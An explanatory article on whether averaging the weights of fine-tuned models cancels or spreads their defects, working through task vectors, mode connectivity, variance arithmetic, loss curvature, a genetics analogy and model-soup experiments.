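# Does averaging the weights of fine-tuned models cancel their separate defects or make them interfere?

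## What is averaged, and what counts as a defect

Model merging combines several trained neural networks into one by doing arithmetic on their weights, the numbers adjusted during training that determine how a network turns inputs into outputs. The simplest method is to average each weight across two or more models with the same architecture. This requires no further training, and the merged model takes no more compute to run than any one of the originals. An ensemble, the older way of combining models, runs all of them and averages their outputs, so the compute it needs grows with each added model. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, trace how merging grew from a way of averaging snapshots of one training run into a routine part of building language models, with its own toolkits and with merged models at the top of public leaderboards.

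People merge models either to combine several trained for the same job into one that is steadier than any of them, or to combine models trained for different jobs into one that does all of them. The doctoral thesis *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) treats these as separate problems, and the difference matters a good deal for judging the result.

### Weights, updates and the plain average

Most merges today combine models fine-tuned from the same base model, a network pretrained on a large, general body of text or images. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specific dataset, which changes the weights. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) named this change the task vector in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. It is the fine-tuned model's weights minus the base model's, with one number per weight. Adding it to the base model's weights restores the fine-tuned model exactly.

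Take a toy base with three weights, (2.0, −1.0, 0.5). Fine-tune A has weights (2.4, −1.0, 0.3) and fine-tune B has (2.0, −0.6, 0.7). Their task vectors are (0.4, 0, −0.2) and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Averaging the two models weight by weight gives (2.2, −0.8, 0.5). Averaging the two task vectors gives (0.2, 0.2, 0), and adding that to the base gives (2.2, −0.8, 0.5) again. The agreement holds for any number of models. If θ₀ stands for the weights of the base and τ₁ to τₙ for the task vectors of n fine-tunes, then

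θ_average = θ₀ + (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ) / n

The plain average equals the base weights plus the mean of the changes made by fine-tuning. In the toy example, only A changed the first weight, so the average keeps half of that change. A and B changed the third weight by equal amounts in opposite directions, so the average returns it to its base value.

Other merges keep the same form but change the scale. Ilharco and colleagues add the task vectors and multiply the sum by a merge coefficient, which they choose by testing on held-out data. For two models, a coefficient of 0.5 gives the plain average, and a coefficient of 1 applies both updates in full. The models that go into a merge are its constituents. A specialist is a constituent fine-tuned for a task that the others never trained on.

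Many fine-tunes come as LoRA adapters. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes the base's weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the update, so the layer computes with W₀ + BA (up to a fixed scaling factor). A square matrix with 12,288 rows, the size the paper cites for GPT-3, has about 151 million entries, while the two thin matrices at rank 2 have about 49,000 in total. Because BA has the same shape as W₀, it can be added into the base afterwards, and for merging purposes it is that layer's task vector. The average of two adapters' updates is (B₁A₁ + B₂A₂)/2. Averaging the B matrices and the A matrices separately, then multiplying, instead gives (B₁A₁ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁ + B₂A₂)/4, where the two middle products combine matrices from different adapters that were never trained together.

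*Rethinking Weight-Averaged Model-merging* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows that averaging weights gives the same result as averaging outputs for a purely linear layer, but not once a nonlinear step follows. Suppose a neuron receives +3 in one model and −3 in the other, and the next step replaces negative values with zero. Averaging the outputs gives 1.5. Averaging the weights first cancels the signal before that step, so both the input and the output are 0.

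### Why the constituents need a common base

A neuron's position within its layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change the function the network computes. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) counts about 10^3498 equivalent orderings for a small three-layer network with 512 neurons per layer, and about 10^55109 for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier.

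Averaging two networks can create a defect that neither had, even when both compute the same function. Suppose each network has two neurons, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The first network has incoming weights (1, −1) and outgoing weights (1, −1), and it returns its input unchanged. The second is the same network with its neurons swapped, so its incoming and outgoing weights are both (−1, 1), and it also returns its input. Every weight in their average is zero, so the averaged network returns 0 for every input.

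Fine-tunes of one base largely avoid this problem, because neuron 17 in each started as the same neuron and usually still has much the same function. The usual test of whether averaging is safe measures error along the straight line between two sets of weights, whose midpoint is their average. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained two copies of a network on the same data in different random orders and measured the error at 30 points along this line. They define the barrier as the highest error on the line minus the mean error of the two ends. Networks with a barrier near zero are called linearly mode connected or, more loosely, are said to lie in the same low-loss region, or basin. In all but the smallest network, copies trained separately from the random starting point had a large barrier, with error rising to the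 level of guessing. The barrier was near zero if the copies were separated only after a little joint training. For ResNet-20 on small images, 3% of the training run was enough, and for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, 20% was.

Fine-tunes diverge much later than that, after all of pretraining. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet on chest X-rays, photographs and rough drawings, and found no barrier between two fine-tunes on the same data. Networks trained from scratch had clear barriers between them, even when both started from the same random weights.

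The size of the updates also matters. Song and Zheng show that the loss of the average exceeds the mean loss of the two models by at most (L/8) × ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖², where L limits how sharply the loss surface can bend and ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ is the distance between the models. Because the models share a base, this is also the distance between their task vectors, so doubling both vectors quadruples the bound. The bound describes the worst case, and nobody knows L for a large network, so it is more useful for showing that larger updates can do more damage than for predicting how much. Distance is also not the only factor. On photographs, the networks that Neyshabur and colleagues trained from scratch ended up about four times as far apart as their fine-tuned networks. On X-rays, the networks trained from scratch were only about a quarter farther apart than the fine-tuned ones, but averaging them was still unsafe.

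Ainsworth and colleagues combined networks without a common base by first putting their neurons in matching order, and for ResNets on small images this removed the barrier altogether. Later work found limits to this result. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, note that it needed networks 16 to 32 times wider than normal. Franke, Heinrich and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin*, saw a much larger loss of performance than the original work reported. For transformers, the architecture behind language models, *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) found that fully re-initialised networks became linearly connected only on small datasets, however the experimenters matched the attention heads. For models of any practical size, a common base is still nearly a requirement.

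It is no guarantee, however. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied fine-tunes of BERT, an early language model, that differed only in their random seed. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The models scored alike on ordinary test data but fell into separate basins with a barrier between them. Models in one basin relied on word overlap, and would tend to accept that "the dog scared the cat" implies "the cat scared the dog". Models in the other relied more on syntax. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) similarly reports that fine-tuning an image model with a large learning rate, or on data where a superficial cue always predicts the label, could put a barrier between the model and its base.

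Frankle, Neyshabur, Juneja and their colleagues all compared models trained on the same task. If the loss stays flat along the line between two such models, that is only weak evidence about averaging a law specialist with a chemistry specialist. Low loss on one test set is also no evidence about behaviour that the test set leaves out.

### Defects, shared and unshared

A defect is an unwanted behaviour that a model acquired in fine-tuning. Examples are the word-overlap habit, a social bias, the ability to recite a passage of private text, and a disposition to give harmful advice. A defect is shared if all the models being averaged have it and unshared if only one or a few do.

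Averaging alone does not remove the base model's faults, because every fine-tune starts from the same weights, θ₀, and averaging leaves θ₀ unchanged. If the base misreads negation, the average of a hundred fine-tunes will misread it too, unless the fine-tuning itself did something about it. Ilharco and colleagues found that GPT-2 Large produced toxic text in 4.8% of samples before fine-tuning and 1.8% after fine-tuning on non-toxic comments. That correction is in the task vector, so averaging dilutes it as readily as it dilutes mistakes introduced by fine-tuning. If the corrected model is averaged with another fine-tune that lacks the correction, the merged model gets half of the corrective update and all of the original fault.

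The averaged models can also share more faults than intended. Neyshabur and colleagues compared the images their networks misclassified and found that two networks fine-tuned from the same base made much the same mistakes, while a fine-tuned network and one trained from scratch disagreed more often. The shared base that makes averaging possible also makes the models' errors less independent.

Two models may both rely on word overlap but have changed different weights to get there. Because averaging acts on the weights, it may change a defect that both models share. Juneja and colleagues found a hint of this when they moved along the line between two models that both relied on word overlap. The loss on sentences designed to expose the habit fell markedly towards the middle. Accuracy on those sentences did not reliably rise, so this is only weak evidence that averaging cures shared defects.

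### Better than what?

Whether a merge succeeded depends on the comparison, and published studies use at least three. One is with the base model before any fine-tuning. Another is with the average score of the fine-tuned models that were merged, which is the score one would expect from picking one of them at random. The most demanding, for models with different skills, is with each specialist's score on its own task.

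The following scores are invented. Two models are fine-tuned from the same base, each on a different task, and each scores slightly lower than the base on the task it was not trained for.

| Model | Translation | Summarising | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 40 | 50 | 45 |
| Translation specialist | 80 | 44 | 62 |
| Summarising specialist | 36 | 84 | 60 |
| Merge | 62 | 66 | 64 |

The merge beats the base on both tasks. Its mean score of 64 is also higher than either specialist's mean and the constituents' average of 61. A paper could truthfully report all of this, but the merge is still worse than each specialist at that specialist's own task. The translation score falls from 80 to 62 and the summarising score also falls by 18 points, so the merge keeps a little under four fifths of each specialist's score.

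Real results show the same spread, though less starkly. Ilharco and colleagues divide the merged model's accuracy on each task by the specialist's. Merging pairs of image specialists preserved 98.9% on average, and their best merge of all eight preserved 91.2%, both far above the base. The 91.2% is a gain over using one general model but a loss compared with using eight separate specialists. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) usefully reports the base's accuracy and the share of specialist accuracy in the same table.

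The definition of a barrier also depends on the choice of baseline. Frankle and colleagues measure it from the mean loss of the two original models, while Song and Zheng measure it from the loss of the worse one. If two models have losses of 0.2 and 0.6 and the model made by averaging their weights has a loss of 0.5, the averaged model is worse than the mean of 0.4 but better than the worse original.

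For defects, where lower is better, the base model can be the hardest baseline to match. Suppose one constituent gives harmful answers to 40% of test questions, the other constituent and the base each do so for 2%, and the merged model does so for 10%. The merged model's rate is less than half the constituents' average of 21%, but five times the base's rate. A developer who wanted no added harm would compare the merged model with the base.

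### Two expectations

Some researchers expect the errors to cancel. Models fine-tuned from the same base share what they learned correctly but make different errors, so averaging their weights should preserve what they share and shrink the errors, just as averaging repeated measurements reduces noise. In an early 2024 article for the newsletter Interconnects, Morrison and a co-author quote the machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson's version of this argument, which is that fine-tunes from the same warm start stay in the same region of low loss, and their average lies nearer the region's flat centre, where small disturbances do little harm.

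The other school expects updates to interfere, because each fine-tuned model needs its changes at full size and in a particular combination, and averaging shrinks them and mixes in changes made for other purposes. The same article describes TIES, a merging method based on the premise that constituent models often change the same weight in opposite directions. Wang and colleagues partly agree with both schools, arguing that averaging steadies a model's predictions but that conflicts between what the constituents learned may explain why some merges disappoint.

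In the toy example, the average keeps half of A's change to the first weight, whether that change produced a skill or a fault.

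## What the arithmetic predicts for shared and unshared defects

How far the errors of several fine-tunes cancel depends on how much their updates have in common. A simple statistical model puts numbers on this. Take a single weight, and write the change that fine-tuning made to it in constituent k as

τₖ = s + εₖ

Here s is the part of the change that all the constituent models share. The disturbance εₖ is specific to one training run and might come from the order of the data or a few mislabelled examples. The disturbances have mean zero and variance v, and any two of them have correlation r. They are uncorrelated when r = 0 and identical when r = 1, in which case they can be treated as part of s.

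Averaging K constituents leaves s as it was. The averaged disturbance gets its variance from K variances of size v and K(K − 1) covariances of size rv, all divided by K², which simplifies to

variance of the mean = v[r + (1 − r)/K]

With four constituents and v = 1, the variance falls to 0.25 if the disturbances are independent, but only to 0.625 if r = 0.5. Adding constituents shrinks only the (1 − r)/K part, so with r = 0.5 even a thousand would leave a variance of just over 0.5. Neyshabur and colleagues found that fine-tunes of one base misclassify much the same images, so their disturbances are unlikely to be fully independent.

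The sum of four independent disturbances, each with variance 1, has variance 4, sixteen times that of their mean. Its standard deviation is therefore four times as large. The shared part also becomes four times as large, so the sum has the same proportion of shared to independent parts as the mean. *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (Lee, Eo and colleagues, 2026) covers both cases with one expression. If a merge multiplies the mean update of K models by a coefficient c, independent disturbances that each have variance v contribute a variance of c²v/K. Raising c increases the size of the shared and unshared parts by the same factor.

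If every model in the average acquired a defect through the same change to the same weights, that defect belongs to s. Suppose four models were trained to classify customer reviews, using data in which the angry reviews were all in capitals. If all four learned to treat capitals as a sign of anger through the same weight change, their average has this defect at full strength, and adding a fifth model trained on the same reviews would not reduce it.

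### An update held by one constituent

Suppose only one of the K fine-tuned models has a change u in its weights. The mean update then contains u/K, which is a quarter of the change in a four-way merge and a tenth in a ten-way merge. If m of the models share the change, the mean contains (m/K)u.

Averaging keeps the same fraction of u whether it encodes knowledge of organic chemistry or a habit of insulting the user. Cancelling errors and forgetting skills are therefore the same operation, named differently depending on whether people wanted the update. Multiplying the mean by K restores both the knowledge and the habit in full.

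If ten models each have a different defect, their average contains all ten defects, each at a tenth of its original size. If the weight changes behind the defects are equally long and point in unrelated directions, the squared length of their average is 10 × (1/10)², or a tenth, of the squared length of any one of them. The average therefore has a much smaller total defect than a typical constituent model, but it has traces of more kinds of defect.

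The amount that averaging removes at each weight is the mean of the squared updates minus the square of the mean update. This is the variance across the constituents, which Lee and colleagues use as their measure of interference. In the toy example from the previous section, the two updates to the first weight were 0.4 and 0. Their squares average 0.08 and the square of their mean is 0.04, so averaging removes 0.04. The updates to the third weight were −0.2 and 0.2. Their squares average 0.04 and their mean is zero, so averaging again removes 0.04.

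The first and third weights have equal variances for different reasons. The models moved in opposite directions on the third, which Lee and colleagues call cancellation. Only one model moved on the first, which they call dispersion. They warn against treating dispersion as noise because these one-sided changes can hold knowledge unique to one specialist. The changes can equally hold a defect unique to one specialist. The two categories describe how the models disagree but don't show which model was right.

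### When a smaller disturbance means a lower loss

Shrinking a disturbance is only useful if it improves the model. Suppose that the loss on some test is quadratic in the region around the constituents, so that its surface has the same curvature throughout. Let θ̄ be the average of the constituents' weights and δₖ = θₖ − θ̄ the displacement of constituent k from it. Then

L(θₖ) = L(θ̄) + g·δₖ + ½ δₖᵀHδₖ

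where g is the slope of the loss at the average and H is the matrix of its curvatures. Now take the mean over all the constituents. The displacements from an average sum to zero, so the slope term drops out, and rearranging gives

L(θ̄) = mean of L(θₖ) − ½ × mean of δₖᵀHδₖ

The averaged model's loss equals the constituents' mean loss minus half the curvature-weighted spread between them. Disagreement between constituents has no effect in directions where the loss is flat. In steeply curved directions, it puts the average's loss far below the constituents' mean, mostly because the constituents that strayed in those directions have high losses themselves.

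A one-weight example shows what this does and does not guarantee. Suppose the weight θ is 0 in the base model and 4 and 6 in two fine-tuned models, so their average is 5. If both models were trained for the same task, with loss (θ − 5)², each has a loss of 1 and the average has a loss of 0. If they were instead trained for different tasks, with losses (θ − 4)² and (θ − 6)², each model has a loss of 0 on its own task and 4 on the other, and the average has a loss of 1 on both.

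In both cases the curvature is 2 and the mean squared displacement is 1, so averaging lowers the mean loss by 1, from 1 to 0 when the models share a task and from 2 to 1 when they specialize in different tasks. Averaging removes the same displacements of −1 and +1 in both cases, but these were errors in the models that shared a task, while in the specialists they were all that fitted each model to its own task rather than the other.

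If the curvature is nowhere negative, the averaged model scores at least as well as the mean of its constituents' scores on every test for which the quadratic assumption holds. It beats the best constituent only if the gain from the spread is larger than that constituent's lead over the mean. Models trained for the same job usually have similar scores, so a modest gain may put the averaged model ahead of all of them. A specialist may be so far ahead of the other constituents on its own task that the same gain leaves the averaged model well short of it.

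L can also measure a defect, such as the rate of harmful answers. By the same argument, the averaged model's rate is then at most the mean rate of the models being averaged. The argument does not limit how far the averaged model's rate can exceed the base model's, because the base model is not included in that mean.

The guarantee fails when the constituents lie in separate low-loss regions. For example, the loss (θ² − 1)² has minima at θ = −1 and θ = +1, with a ridge between them at θ = 0. A model at either minimum has a loss of 0, but the average of the two has a loss of 1. No single quadratic describes this surface. Near the ridge the curvature is negative, so averaging different models there gives a higher loss than the mean of their individual losses.

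For two models a distance d apart, with constant curvature h along the line between them, the formula gives a gain of hd²/8. Song and Zheng's worst-case bound from the previous section is the same expression with h at its most negative value. A greater distance between the models therefore increases both the gain inside a valley and the damage across a ridge. A quadratic tends to describe a real loss surface less well over longer distances, so the formula is least reliable for large updates.

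### Disagreement in the outputs

A similar identity for outputs dates from the early work on ensembles. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, studied committees of networks that average their numerical predictions. They defined the committee's ambiguity on an input as the mean squared distance between its members' predictions and the committee's own. The squared errors then obey

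error of the committee = mean error of the members − ambiguity

Suppose the right answer is 10 and two networks predict 9 and 15. Their squared errors are 1 and 25, with a mean of 13. The committee predicts 12, which is 3 away from each member's prediction, so the ambiguity is 9. The committee's squared error is therefore 13 − 9 = 4, much lower than the mean but higher than the better network's error. If both networks predict 15, the ambiguity is zero and the committee has the same error as its members. This decomposition is exact for squared error. It depends only on the networks' outputs, so their weights may be entirely different.

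The ambiguity depends only on predictions, so one can measure it without knowing the right answers. Krogh and Vedelsby point out that the members' mean error can never be smaller than their ambiguity, so strong disagreement proves that some of them are wrong. A developer can therefore find signs of an unshared defect by comparing the answers of several fine-tunes, without any labelled data, but this comparison will miss a defect that makes them all give the same wrong answer.

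Averaging weights is not the same as averaging outputs, so a merge has this guarantee only approximately. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, worked out how good the approximation is. The gap between the merged model's output and the ensemble's is of the order of Δ², where Δ is the largest distance from any constituent to the average. They then split the merged model's expected squared error on new data into four terms:

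expected error = bias² + variance/K + ((K − 1)/K) × covariance + locality term

| Term | What it measures | What averaging K models does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | The error left in the mean prediction over all possible runs of the training recipe | Leaves it unchanged |
| Variance | How far one run's predictions stray from that mean | Divides it by K |
| Covariance | How far two runs stray in the same direction | Keeps nearly all of it when K is large |
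| Locality | How far the constituents lie from their average | Introduces it |

Defects that the recipe produces every time are bias, those that appear in one run by accident are variance, and those that tend to appear together contribute covariance. If the covariance is r times the variance, the variance and covariance terms add up to v[r + (1 − r)/K], the same formula derived above for weights, now applied to predictions. The locality term, which an ordinary ensemble doesn't have, accounts for the damage that averaging can do when the weights are too far apart for the merged model to approximate the ensemble.

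Ramé and colleagues tested the bias prediction on coloured handwritten digits, where colour correlates with the label in training and the correlation reverses in the test. Every run learned the colour cue, and averaging did not help. On this account, averaging any number of models will not remove a shortcut that they all learned from the training data.

Their other experiments tested differences in style rather than reversed cues. They trained networks on clip art, product pictures and photographs, and tested them on a fourth style, art. Averaging the weights gave a larger improvement over the individual models when those models made different mistakes. As the number of models grew to 60, an average of models from separate training runs gradually came to outperform an average of snapshots from one run. But when the runs used extreme training settings or started with different final layers,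 the average could do worse than the individual models. Diversity reduces the covariance, but too much of it moves the weights too far apart for averaging to work well.

Mixing training objectives also helped a little. The best averages of models trained with any one of three objectives classified between 67.7% and 68.4% of the art images correctly, and a mixture of all three reached 69.1%. This may be because a defect specific to one objective is shared when all the averaged models use that objective, but unshared when their objectives differ. However, Ramé and colleagues report no margin of error for these figures, and the extra variety may have helped in other ways.

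Their decomposition assumes that the constituent models come from the same distribution of training runs and share one set of right answers. It therefore fits four attempts at the same classifier much better than it fits a law specialist and a chemistry specialist. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Generalization Framework for Model Merging*, call merging across different tasks the least understood case.

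### Why behaviour need not fade in proportion

Shrinking an update to a quarter of its size does not necessarily shrink the resulting behaviour to a quarter. Suppose a model scores two possible answers and always gives the higher-scoring one. In the base model, the harmless answer scores 2 points higher. One fine-tuned model's update adds 10 points to the harmful answer, which then wins by 8. Assume, generously, that the points shrink in proportion to the update. If this model is averaged with three that lack the update, the harmful answer gets 2.5 extra points and still wins by half a point, so the merged model gives it every time. If it is averaged with nine such models, the harmful answer gets only 1 extra point and loses, so the defect no longer shows up in testing.

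However, a tenth of the update is still in the weights. A prompt that favours the harmful answer by a little over 1 point would bring the behaviour back in the merged model but have no visible effect on the base model. A clean result on one set of prompts is therefore weaker evidence about the merged model than about a model that never had the defect.

Language models often sample answers according to their probabilities instead of always taking the one with the top score. If the probability follows the usual logistic curve, the base model gives the harmful answer 12% of the time and the defective constituent gives it almost always. The four-way average gives it 62% of the time and the ten-way average 27%. The decline is smoother than before but still far from proportional, which would mean rates of about 34% and 21%.

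The same threshold can remove a skill that has a small margin. If the base model scores the correct answer 2 points below the best wrong answer, and an update raises the correct answer by 3 points, halving the update leaves it half a point short. A model that picks the highest-scoring answer then gets every such question wrong.

Behaviour can also weaken more than the weight changes do, because layers work in sequence. Suppose fine-tuning adds a skill by changing one layer to produce a new signal and a later layer to respond to it. If averaging halves both the signal and the later layer's sensitivity to it, the final effect is a quarter of its original size. Small losses at each step also compound over long tasks. A model that gets each step of a 50-step calculation right 99% of the time completes about 60% of such calculations correctly, while one with 97% accuracy per step completes about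 22%.

This gives some reason to expect averaging to harm a long piece of reasoning more than a crude habit that needs only one large change. But that is not a safe rule for skills and defects in general, because some skills are robust, and a defect that responds only to a particular trigger may depend on several changes working together. The arithmetic predicts how much of an update remains, but finding out how much of the behaviour remains requires testing the merged model.

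### Recombination and blending

The idea that merging models could remove their defects has a close parallel in genetics, where sexual reproduction can produce offspring with fewer harmful mutations than either parent. Averaging also combines more than one parent, but it removes defects through a different step.

In an asexual population, offspring inherit all of their parent's harmful mutations and sometimes acquire a new one. *The Ratchet and the Red Queen*, a book chapter on the evolution of sex, quotes the geneticist Hermann Muller's 1964 observation that no line in such a population can come to have fewer mutations than the least-loaded line already has. If chance wipes out that line, the minimum number of mutations rises, and only a rare reverse mutation can lower it again. The chapter credits Joseph Felsenstein with naming this process Muller's ratchet in 1974. It also describes a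 simulated population of 100,000 in which only five individuals had the fewest mutations, and the minimum rose four times in 400 generations.

*Sex and the Evolution of Recombination* (Felsenstein, 1988) explains how recombination can restore mutation-free combinations of genes. If A and B are the healthy versions of two genes and a and b are the harmful ones, an individual that received aB from one parent and Ab from the other can shuffle them and pass on AB, free of both mutations. If the genes shuffle independently, a quarter of its reproductive cells have AB, a quarter have ab, and half have one mutation each.

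Shuffling by itself repairs no mutations, so the average per cell is still one, but some cells now have none (AB) and others have two (ab). Natural selection can then favour the descendants of AB and remove those of ab. Each version of a gene is passed on whole, so the healthy A works as well in the offspring as it did in the parent.

Averaging two models, one with defect a and the other with defect b, produces one model with half of each harmful update. The mean load is the same as under recombination, but recombination can produce a descendant with neither defect, which can then be selected, while averaging cannot.

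Many nineteenth-century naturalists thought heredity worked this way. Charles Darwin accepted blending inheritance, in which the offspring's make-up is halfway between its parents'. In *The Nature of Inheritance*, the opening chapter of his 1930 book on natural selection, Fisher recounts Darwin's view that without selection, sexual reproduction would make variations neutralise one another and die away. Charlesworth and Edwards (2018), in *A century of variance*, describe the engineer Fleeming Jenkin's objection. With random mating, blending halves the genetic variance in every generation, so it soon uses up the differences that selection needs. The variance formula gives the same halving for two unrelated parents (K = 2, r = 0).

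Blending inheritance dilutes a valuable new trait as quickly as a harmful one. When an individual with the trait mates with one that lacks it, their offspring has the trait at half strength. After ten such generations, a descendant has less than a thousandth of the original trait. If genes are instead inherited whole, a descendant ten generations down a single line has a one in 1,024 chance of inheriting the gene, but if it does, it has the gene at full strength. A developer who repeatedly averages a model with others that lack its skill dilutes that skill, as blending would.

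The contrast simplifies the genetics. Felsenstein notes that recombination can break up good combinations as well as bad ones, and that the ratchet is a fairly weak force under many conditions. In simulations that *The Ratchet and the Red Queen* reports, a population of clones drove out its sexual competitors within 50 generations and died of accumulated mutations only after about 500. Copying each weight whole from one model or the other would not turn merging into recombination either, because a skill may depend on thousands of weights that changed together, and a random half of them may not preserve even half of the skill.

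Developers can select which models to average themselves. Ramé and colleagues tried a procedure, known elsewhere as a greedy soup, that ranks the models by accuracy on held-out data and adds each one only if the averaged model does not get worse. But the procedure accepts or rejects whole models, so it cannot keep a model's valuable skill while excluding its harmful habit. If the held-out data never bring out the habit, it has no influence on the choice.

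## Averaging fine-tunes of the same task: image classifiers and reward models

Developers usually fine-tune a model many times with different settings, keep the run that scores best on held-out data and discard the rest. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, instead averaged the weights of these runs and called the result a soup. Averaging has its best chance of cancelling defects here because all the runs learn the same task from the same data. Every run should have what the task requires, while many accidents of training should be in only one run, so averaging would dilute them.

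### Seventy-two versions of one classifier

Their main experiment began with a small version of CLIP, a model pretrained on images paired with text. They fine-tuned it 72 times on ImageNet, each time choosing the learning rate, number of passes through the data, image distortions and some other settings at random. They tested the models on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on five shifted tests, which show the same kinds of object in unfamiliar forms, such as sketches. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly. "Best" and "second best" refer to accuracy on ImageNet.

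| Method | ImageNet | Mean of the five shifted tests |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Second-best single model | 79.89 | 43.87 |
| Plain average (uniform soup) | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| Greedy soup | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Output ensemble | 81.19 | 50.77 |
| Greedy output ensemble | 81.90 | 49.44 |

The plain average of all 72 models was 0.4 points worse than the best single model on ImageNet but 3.6 points better on the shifted tests. The average may have done better there because runs that had learned the task about equally well still differed a good deal on unfamiliar pictures, which left more unshared error for averaging to reduce. The two best runs, for example, were half a point apart on ImageNet but four points apart on the shifted tests.

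The plain average also included some poor models. Runs with a high learning rate can end up separated from the others by a loss barrier. Wortsman and colleagues saw the plain average beat the best individual model only when all the models were accurate, as with 12 fine-tunes of ALIGN, another model pretrained on images and text.

### The greedy soup is a selection procedure

The greedy soup leaves out constituents that make the average worse. It works as follows:

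1. Set aside about 2% of the training images, measure every fine-tune's accuracy on them, and sort the models from best to worst.
2. Start the soup with the best model.
3. Average the models already in the soup with the next one on the list, and measure this average on the same held-out images.
4. Keep the new model if accuracy is at least as high as before, and reject it otherwise.
5. Continue to the end of the list and return the plain average of the models kept.

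The greedy soup kept five of the 72 CLIP models. An update found in only one of those five keeps 1/5 of its size, compared with 1/72 in a plain average of all 72. The greedy soup therefore dilutes unshared updates much less, and relies on the held-out test to exclude the worst of them.

The greedy procedure starts with the best model and never accepts a drop in accuracy on the held-out images, so the soup cannot score below that model on them. A plain average has no such guarantee. The greedy soup's 0.65-point lead over the best single model on ImageNet is therefore evidence for averaging and selection together. When Wortsman and colleagues went through the models in random order instead of sorting them first, the soup reached 80.79% on ImageNet and 51.30% on the shifted tests. Its ImageNet lead over the best single model was 0.41 points, so sorting accounted for a little over a third of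 the greedy soup's lead.

The held-out images came from ImageNet, so the procedure selected for accuracy on ImageNet. The greedy soup scored about a point higher than the plain average on ImageNet but 0.7 points lower on the shifted tests. Greedy selection also raised the ImageNet accuracy of output ensembles by 0.7 points and lowered their accuracy on the shifted tests by 1.3 points.

Wortsman and colleagues repeated the procedure with 58 fine-tunes of ViT-G, a much larger image model. The greedy soup kept 14 of them and reached 90.94% on ImageNet, a record at the time, while the single model that did best on the held-out images reached 90.72%. On the shifted tests, the soup scored 85.02% and the single model 84.38%. Even the best single model for each test, picked using the test results, scored lower than the soup, at 90.78% and 84.68%. The margins are small, but the soup's advantage over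 the model chosen on held-out images was statistically significant on every test except ObjectNet, one of the five shifted sets.

The gains were smaller on text. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned BERT 32 times for each of four classification tasks. The greedy soup matched the best single model on two tasks and beat it by 0.5 and 0.7 points on the other two. They called these experiments preliminary.

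One fault that averaging did not fix was poor calibration. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Combining the outputs of 20 models that differed only in their random seed improved calibration, but averaging their weights did not. This may be because the training recipe made every run overconfident, which would make the fault a shared one. Combining outputs can still reduce shared overconfidence, because the combined prediction is less confident where the models disagree.

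Wortsman and colleagues also derived an approximation for when a soup should do better than an ensemble of the same two models. With the models mixed in proportions 1 − α and α,

loss of soup − loss of ensemble ≈ (α(1 − α)/2) × (β²V − C)

C is the curvature of the soup's loss along the line between the models. V measures how differently the two models score the possible answers, with more weight on answers to which the soup assigns high probability, and β is a scaling factor that calibrates the soup's confidence. Positive curvature favours the soup, as in the quadratic valley of the previous section. Disagreement between the models favours the ensemble, but it has little effect when the models are similar or the soup is confident. The approximation generally predicted whether the soup or the ensemble would do better, as long as models trained at the highest learning rate were excluded. Models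 trained with very large steps end up far from the base model, and their ensembles did better than their soups.

### How different should the constituents be?

Wortsman and colleagues measured the angle between the task vectors of pairs of CLIP fine-tunes. The closer the angle was to 90 degrees, the more the averaged model tended to gain over the pair's mean accuracy. Changing the learning rate or the image distortions between runs produced wider angles than changing only the seed. These results agree with the expectation that diverse errors cancel.

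A later test of the same models seems to contradict it. In *Model soups need only one ingredient*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2026) merged all 2,415 pairs of 70 CLIP fine-tunes that Wortsman and colleagues had released. Many merges did worse than the better model in the pair on both ImageNet and the shifted tests. Only some merges improved on both, and these came from pairs whose weight updates, or task vectors, pointed in similar directions.

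Part of the disagreement comes from the baseline. Wortsman and colleagues compared the averaged model with the pair's mean accuracy, while Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared it with the better model of the pair. A pair with very different training settings is more likely to include one weak model. If two models score 80% and 70% and the averaged model scores 78%, it is three points above their mean but two below the better model. A wide angle can therefore look good against the first baseline and bad against the second.

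The two teams also merged the models differently. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues used Model Stock, an earlier method that multiplies the mean update in each layer by a merge coefficient

λ = 2 cos α / (1 + cos α)

where α is now the angle between the two updates in that layer. For identical directions λ is 1, which gives the plain average. For a cosine of 0.5 it is 0.67, for a cosine of 0.1 it is 0.18, and at a right angle it is zero, which returns the layer to its base weights.

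In the shared-and-unshared model from the previous section, λ is the shared part's fraction of the mean update's squared length. Write the two updates as s + ε₁ and s + ε₂, where the disturbances ε₁ and ε₂ have equal length and are perpendicular to s and to each other. If S is the squared length of s and E that of each disturbance, the cosine between the updates is S/(S + E). Averaging leaves s unchanged and halves the squared length of the disturbance, so the shared part's fraction is S/(S + E/2), which equals λ. Model Stock therefore shrinks a layer's mean update more when the shared part makes up less of it.

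For a poorly aligned pair, the method returns something close to the base model, which was not fine-tuned on ImageNet. The poor results for such pairs may therefore come as much from this shrinking toward the base model as from interference between the updates, and they do not show that a plain average would have done equally badly. The published comparison of alignment is also limited, because Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues plot the layer-by-layer cosines for just one randomly chosen pair that merged well and one that merged badly.

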